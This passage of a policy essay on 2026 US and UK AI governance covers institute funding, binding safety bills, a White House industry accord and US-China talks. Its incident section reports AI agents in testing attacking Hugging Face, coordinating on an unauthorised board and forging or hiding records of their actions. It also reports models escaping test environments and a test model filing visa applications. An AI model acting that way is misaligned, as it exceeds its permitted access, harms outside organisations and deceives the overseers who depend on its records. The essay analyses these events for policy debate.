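The staff would include ten cyber experts, ten biology experts, ten people to look for Chinese Communist Party influence in models and five to monitor other foreign risks. None of the specialist posts is for loss of control, even though the report mentions it as a danger and Founders Pledge, which wants to make an AI takeover harder, helped to pay for the report. If Congress funded exactly these posts, the hawks would get specialists in their concerns, but work on loss of control would depend on whether the 20 general scientists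 had time for it.

Obernolte's bill to make CAISI permanent would give it $20 million a year. A House committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million but withdrew an amendment for that amount, saying it was too early to know the right figure. According to Transformer, a House rule capped the sum at $20 million anyway.

Britain spends much more on its institute than the United States does. Transformer says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that AISI would receive £240 million. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its annual budget at about £66 million, and at that rate the money would last a little over three and a half years.

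In October 2026 the British government added £120 million for AISI. The announcement, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), promises research on AI capabilities and risks, but doesn't mention loss of control or specify the period the money covers. The package also includes £165 million for protection against biological threats, £60 million for AI cyber defences and £70 million for a centre that finds software flaws.

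Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. If this is additional to the other sums, the five items total £455 million, of which 9 per cent is specifically for rogue agents. Including all of AISI's new money raises the share to 35 per cent, but that is an overestimate because AISI also tests for misuse.

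The British package therefore pays for some work on loss of control, though most of the money goes to threats that hawks would recognise. The unit for rogue agents would deal mainly with incidents after they happen. Research into why a model disobeys has to compete with other work for AISI's general budget. The £15 million that launched the Alignment Project equals about 6 per cent of AISI's £240 million settlement, and AISI did not provide all of it.

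### Security officials and CAISI

Although CAISI has a security remit, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and others told it in June 2026 to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A White House memo on national security that month also left CAISI out of its section on AI threats.

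The centre continued to test models in private but had little influence over government decisions. It appears to have tested Fable 5 days before the government used export controls to take it off the market, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected that decision.

CAISI's leadership was unstable too. In April the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. He had worked for Anthropic, which was then quarrelling with the administration. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then.

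By November the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change followed a September order for departments to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*). Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that trouble the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money.

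AISI is part of a government department, so it has less independence than a court or a central bank. But it appears to have had more influence than CAISI on both companies and officials. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. These close ties to government have not stopped AISI from publishing.

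### The argument that AI developers weaken safety standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, warn about the language that the two camps use. They argue that AI companies and AI-safety organisations use an alleged arms race and speculative existential risks to justify lower safety standards than other dangerous technologies have to meet.

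They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later worked on civilian nuclear power. Starr thought technical experts should estimate a technology's risks, while the public, through its representatives, should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, with a much lower target for designers. In a country of 340 million, that limit would allow about 34,000 deaths a year. Many people would find that far too high, but they could at least see the number and argue about it.

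Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers have taken over the public's role in this decision. Developers have also loosened the meaning of engineering terms such as "safety case", traditionally a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The armed forces, afraid of falling behind China, then adopt AI systems that would fail the usual safety checks. Those systems make mistakes and contain flaws an enemy could exploit, so trying to win the race could leave the United States weaker.

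Their argument is mainly about military AI, but part of it applies to the testing institutes. AISI can report how often a model takes over a simulated network, but no law sets the success rate that is too high for release. Anthropic decided for itself to withhold Mythos Preview from the public. In doing so it chose how much risk the public should bear, even if many people would call the decision responsible. For cars, by contrast, American officials run crash tests, publish the results and set national safety standards.

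The British decision to exclude bias also fits their concern. Starr distinguished disasters that kill many people at once from harm to individuals, and thought democracies should consider both. An institute that studies weapons and large cyberattacks but ignores unfair decisions about individuals gives more weight to disasters.

Their account of who weakens standards fits CAISI's history less well. Lutnick, a politician, announced that standards would no longer limit innovators, and White House officials stopped CAISI's reports, while OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre. Developers may like a voluntary tester because it can't block a release, so OpenAI's support doesn't prove it wants strict oversight. But AISI's tests have found weaknesses that developers then disclosed, which is hard to describe as lowering safety standards.

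Loss-of-control advocates also have a good answer to the objection that existential risk is too speculative for proper safety engineering. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened from the steps that could lead to them, and RepliBench breaks self-replication into steps in a similar way. For example, a hypothetical model with an independent 50 per cent chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four about 6 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, it would do so about 66 per cent of the time. Such an estimate would be rough because real steps are not independent; a more capable model will probably improve at all of them together.

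Khlaaf and Myers West are right that a government with a good estimate would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Their argument gives loss-of-control advocates a reason to want public thresholds as well as more tests.

### Whether the security label helped

A supporter of the new names could reply that the American institute might not have survived under its old name. President Trump had revoked the Biden order that led to its creation, and his officials associated "AI safety" with censorship and regulation. A centre that tested Chinese models was easier for them to defend. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, supports making the centre permanent.

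This is plausible, but the budget offers only limited support for it. CAISI received $10 million a year before and after the change, so the security label may have prevented a cut but did not increase funding. The label may also have made the centre more vulnerable in 2026, when officials with stronger security credentials claimed authority over the same work. A body responsible for technical safety might have had a more distinct role, though it might not have survived until then.

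The British evidence is also ambiguous. AISI's £240 million came four months after its renaming, but the government had already given the taskforce that became the institute £100 million in 2023, when ministers were happy to talk about AI safety. The British trade body techUK had also asked for more AISI funding before the October 2026 budget, as it says in *Budget Bytes* (2026). The security label may have made the money easier to justify to hawks, but AISI had other supporters.

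Accidents involving AI agents may have done more than either label to win money for work on loss of control. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Obernolte told a House hearing that this "loss of control" showed why CAISI's work was urgent. In October the British minister for AI announced preparations for serious incidents involving autonomous systems. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes these preparations as part of a wider plan for resilience. Politicians in both countries were now willing to name the danger, but Congress, unlike Britain, had not promised new money to deal with it.

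## Binding safety rules after the 2026 agent incidents

DNA screening and software repair require little from the companies that build advanced AI. Binding safety rules would restrain those companies directly, so a hawk who wants America to stay ahead of China has more reason to oppose such rules. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Some Republicans in Congress now want binding rules, but President Trump and much of his party still prefer voluntary ones.

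### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR and Redwood Research published an independent review on 26 August, and MeriTalk reported its main findings. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. Agents also looked for ways to change or hide records of their actions. The reviewers found successful forgeries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked but described the forgery as small-scale.

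OpenAI didn't know for about a week that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, according to a congressional letter reported in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, so a duty to report them, such as Senator Gillibrand's proposed 72-hour rule, would achieve little without better monitoring.

Anthropic later warned that its own models had left their test environments and gained access to outside organisations (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Meta made a similar disclosure. In October a new White House task force took up another Anthropic case, in which a test model had submitted visa applications (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

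These incidents are strong evidence that leading companies can fail to contain the agents they already have, but weaker evidence about a system that its developer can't shut down, which is what loss-of-control advocates fear most. They are also awkward for hawks, because American companies' agents attacked other organisations with no foreign enemy involved.

### Two letters to Congress

In August three conservative groups asked House Republican leaders to put chip controls in the defence bill. On 16 September a larger coalition argued in a letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), that the summer's incidents showed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The coalition wanted the government, rather than companies, to set mandatory safety standards for AI developers. It also asked for compulsory independent audits, including audits of models that companies use only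 internally, and for Congress to leave stronger state laws in place.

| Letter | Signatories |
|---|---|
| August, on chips | American Compass, Foundation for American Innovation, Heritage Action |
| September, AI groups | Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, FAR.AI, Future of Life Institute, Humans in Control, Secure AI Project |
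| September, consumer, civic and other groups | Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, Common Sense Media, Common Cause, Issue One, Demand Progress Action, CommonDefense.us, Tech Oversight Project, Design It For Us, Institute for Family Studies, Economic Security Project Action |
| September, individuals | Alex Bores, Malo Bourgon, Daniel Kokotajlo, Girish Sastry, Alexander Turner |

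No name appears on both letters. This proves less than it seems to, because the August letter had only three signatories and the letters covered different subjects. A group may also be missing from a letter because nobody asked it to sign.

Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund both endorsed the Chip Security Act, one of the three bills in the conservative letter. The Foundation for American Innovation wants mandatory DNA screening, so it doesn't oppose all binding rules. But nothing in either letter suggests that the three conservative groups would accept binding rules for American AI developers. On chip security and rules for AI developers, the only known support across the two camps is the safety groups' endorsement of the hawks' chip bill.

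The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, signed the September letter, so the split isn't simply between left and right. The letter mentions national security but not China, and it doesn't address hawks' worry that American rules might help Beijing.

### Hawley and other Republicans who want rules

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri and a longstanding critic of Beijing, is the clearest example of a hawk who wants to restrain AI companies. His bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, S. 2938, would make the Department of Energy test advanced AI and assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents". According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), these include loss of control, a foreign adversary turning a system into a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or jobs. The definition covers the main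 fears of both camps. In September the two senators pressed for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

Hawley also wants companies to pay for the damage their agents do. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, he described a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The bill would also confirm that criminal hacking laws apply to AI companies and to users who deploy agents to commit crimes. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, warned the hearing that some criminal laws require proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. He recommended strict liability, under which even a careful developer pays for harm. Hawley's recklessness standard would be easier for a hawk to accept, because a careful company could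 keep developing quickly without much fear of lawsuits. But the victim would have to show, for example, that running 1,200 poorly isolated agents was reckless and not just a mistake.

Most of the other Republicans at the hearing were closer to the president's position. Rick Scott of Florida said the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that America had to stay competitive in AI. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears about the technology but said the country must not fall behind China.

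Ten House members wrote to their leaders on 15 September asking for quick action on AI oversight. Three were Republicans: Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick. On 19 November, 26 members founded the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to brief colleagues, help write bills and respond when AI systems cause incidents. Seven of the founders were Republicans, including Nathaniel Moran of Texas, one of the caucus's three chairs. Those seven made up just over a quarter of the founders but only about 3 per cent of House Republicans.

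Neither the letter nor the caucus commits anyone to a particular rule. The letter called for "appropriate guardrails", and the caucus wants "targeted" measures that don't endanger innovation. This is close to the outcome Stix and Maas thought worst, agreement on a vague principle with no policy attached. The most demanding House bill so far has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The bill is new and may attract more Republicans, but the party's support seems to shrink as commitments become more specific.

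### The White House accord

On 14 September Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX". He argued that the government already had enough power over AI companies and that more restrictions could help China. He nevertheless signed an accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX on 29 September, which he called "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

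The White House then created the Super Intelligence Force to decide how the government should handle AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reporting of incidents, but they did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting. Emil Michael, a defence under-secretary, will build a system for companies to report break-ins and other problems.

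The accord had no firm dates until 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The controls are supposed to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", which is what happened at Hugging Face.

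The accord therefore gives loss-of-control advocates some of what they want, and it should take effect sooner than any law. But companies will write their own standards and choose their own auditors, who have less reason to be strict with a customer that can replace them. The accord also sets no legal penalty for a company that misses a deadline.

### What a binding law might require

By early December Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI (the most advanced models). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy wrote the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff wrote the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan wrote the revised FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has also sent Congress a draft bill, which *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes. The table compares all four proposals with the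 White House accord.

| Proposal | Safety standards | Outside testing | Power to stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Set by government | Government staff inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block release | Stronger ones remain |
| MONITOR Act | Approval needed for a licence | Independent organisations | No release without approval | Stronger ones remain |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | No binding federal standards | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models | Stronger ones remain |
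| Anthropic's draft | Companies publish safety plans | Evaluators registered with the government | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Overrides some |
| White House accord | Set by companies | Auditors hired by companies | None | Unaffected |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the September coalition's demands. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy said that companies should show they had "done their homework" before wide release, and that states such as Utah should be free to add safeguards. Her reasons for supporting the act have little to do with China.

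State laws have divided other supporters. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an earlier proposal by Trahan and Obernolte that would have overridden state laws for three years. Trahan's new version protects the stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not joined it. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a September Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state laws. A single national standard may win over Republicans who want less regulation overall, but it would lose the support of groups that signed the September letter.

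Anthropic's draft sets a high bar for stopping a model. Officials would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No disclosed incident has done that much harm, so the government might have struggled to meet this test before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic has an interest in the wording because officials used export controls to take its Fable 5 model off the market, and the draft would require them to persuade a judge before suspending a model.

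Votes for a strict law will be hard to find. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to agree even if every Democrat did. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require every Democrat plus 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans, and the new caucus started with seven.

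Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, has at least said he hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Speaker Mike Johnson better reflects the views of most House Republicans. He supports adding chip restrictions to the defence bill, but in September he said Congress should "not smother American innovation" with domestic rules.

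### Whether slowing down gives China the lead

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for the industry to slow down and allow more time for safety work. Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed support. Binding rules wouldn't necessarily slow the industry down, because a company can report incidents and admit auditors without delaying its research much. The SAFE AI Act goes further and would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of their development, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Objections about China apply much more strongly to these powers than to audits.

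The argument for speed starts from the claim that leading in AI will bring military and economic power. Loss-of-control advocates can accept this claim for systems people can control, and they disagree with hawks mainly about what follows from it.

Hawks add that China won't slow down if America does. Trump said in September that President Xi Jinping had promised to do nothing to stand in AI's way. Even if that is Xi's policy, China might still agree to slow down if America promised to do the same. But America would take a serious risk if it slowed down first and hoped China would follow.

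Hawks also claim that the American lead is too small to risk on a pause. In April 2025, *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) said that Chinese systems usually matched the best American ones some months later and that the gap had narrowed, though chip controls may since have changed this. A small lead does make a pause riskier, but Brundage and Werner also conclude from it that the United States can't keep powerful AI to itself for long. In their view, export controls delay China, and each tenfold increase in computing power improves performance by much less than tenfold. Washington will therefore have to live with advanced Chinese AI whatever it does.

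The last, often unstated, claim in the hawks' argument is that a lead is useful only if the country that builds a system stays in control of it. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than people in every field, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A hawk could reply that the Hugging Face attack was a failure of isolation that better security would have prevented. That may be true of today's agents, but it is less reassuring about systems that can find flaws their guards have missed.

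The loss-of-control advocates' argument is also incomplete. Although a lead in uncontrollable systems protects nobody, falling behind doesn't help if China then builds the same systems. A pause is also useful only if developers use the time to make their models safer.

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on these claims. Suppose that if America races, it keeps its lead but has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. If it slows down, that chance falls to 5 per cent, but there is a 30 per cent chance that China takes the lead and runs the same 10 per cent risk of losing control. The overall chance of losing control is then 6.5 per cent. Slowing down lowers that chance by 3.5 percentage points but adds a 30 per cent chance of a Chinese lead, so it is worthwhile if losing control would be more than about nine times as bad as a Chinese lead.

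Many hawks would accept that comparison if losing control meant human extinction. They would be more likely to dispute the 10 per cent figure. If every chance of losing control were 100 times smaller, the disaster would have to be about 860 times as bad as a Chinese lead to justify slowing down. Better evidence about whether developers can control their models would therefore do more to narrow this dispute than more argument about how dangerous China is.

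If an agreement with China cut its chance of taking the lead from 30 to 5 per cent, slowing down would be worthwhile even if losing control were only slightly worse than a Chinese lead. Talks with Beijing are therefore a large part of the case for slowing down.

### Talks with Beijing

Brundage and Werner want the United States to compete with China and cooperate on shared dangers at the same time, as it did with the Soviet Union. The two superpowers built rival nuclear arsenals but also signed arms-control treaties and set up hotlines. An AI agreement would need verification, probably by tracking computing power. Brundage and Werner also warn that China may cut corners on safety, or even go to war, if it thinks America wants to use AI to threaten Communist Party rule. They suggest that Washington could show good faith by repairing open-source software that everyone uses.

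On 18 September, 29 House Democrats asked the administration to raise AI safety with China the following week. Their letter sought common safety standards, a crisis hotline, limits on the spread of advanced AI to others, and contact between researchers (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). Five of the seven Democrats who signed the 15 September House letter on AI rules also signed this one. None of the three Republicans who signed the earlier letter did, though the organisers may not have asked them.

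Gregory Meeks, who led the letter, had also praised the compromise on the AI OVERWATCH Act, so a legislator can evidently support both chip limits and talks. Beijing may see the two as harder to combine, since it has denounced the chip bills.

After Xi's state visit in late September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed on a channel for AI safety. But both had rebuffed recent calls to slow down, as *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) notes.

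They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. No written statement from the talks included this promise. China's state news agency said Xi had proposed working together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent also said that America would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

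A promise about military decisions would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a company's tests. Neither leader has publicly offered to limit the development of more powerful models. The safety channel could still help after an accident, because a country under attack from a rogue AI will want to know quickly that its rival didn't order the attack.

### Whether to trust nationalist allies

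Some loss-of-control advocates want to work with American nationalists who dislike the technology industry. Nationalists who object to rule by unaccountable companies, or to risking their children's future to beat China, can vote for limits on AI without caring about technical safety research. Advocates also need Republican votes, and few other Republicans have a reason to oppose the president on this subject.

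Opponents of such an alliance doubt that it would last. Some nationalists mainly resent chatbots that seem to disagree with their politics, and might lose interest if companies changed them. Others might adopt whatever position Trump took. Advocates cannot rely much on his statements. In 2025 Brundage and Werner cited his remark about AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away" as a sign that he understood the danger of losing control. By September 2026 he was calling such fears a hoax, and in November he described the technology as "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it". His willingness to bargain with Xi, which Brundage and Werner also predicted, has proved more durable.

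Hawley's position is better evidence that the alliance could work, since he has kept pressing for binding rules after the president rejected them. But nationalists who distrust international institutions may not support joint limits with China. If they don't, advocates would have to find the votes for a treaty elsewhere, because domestic rules alone would leave Americans exposed to a system that escaped from a Chinese laboratory.

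Advocates can rely less on trust by asking for both sides' measures in the same law. They have not managed this with chips. The Chip Security Act will probably become law while the main frontier AI bills wait until 2027, so the hawks will have their chip controls whether or not they support safety rules. Giving security agencies more power in return for their help could also go wrong if, as Leicht fears, those agencies later shut the advocates out. S. 2938 would at least put its testing programme in the Department of Energy rather than an intelligence agency.
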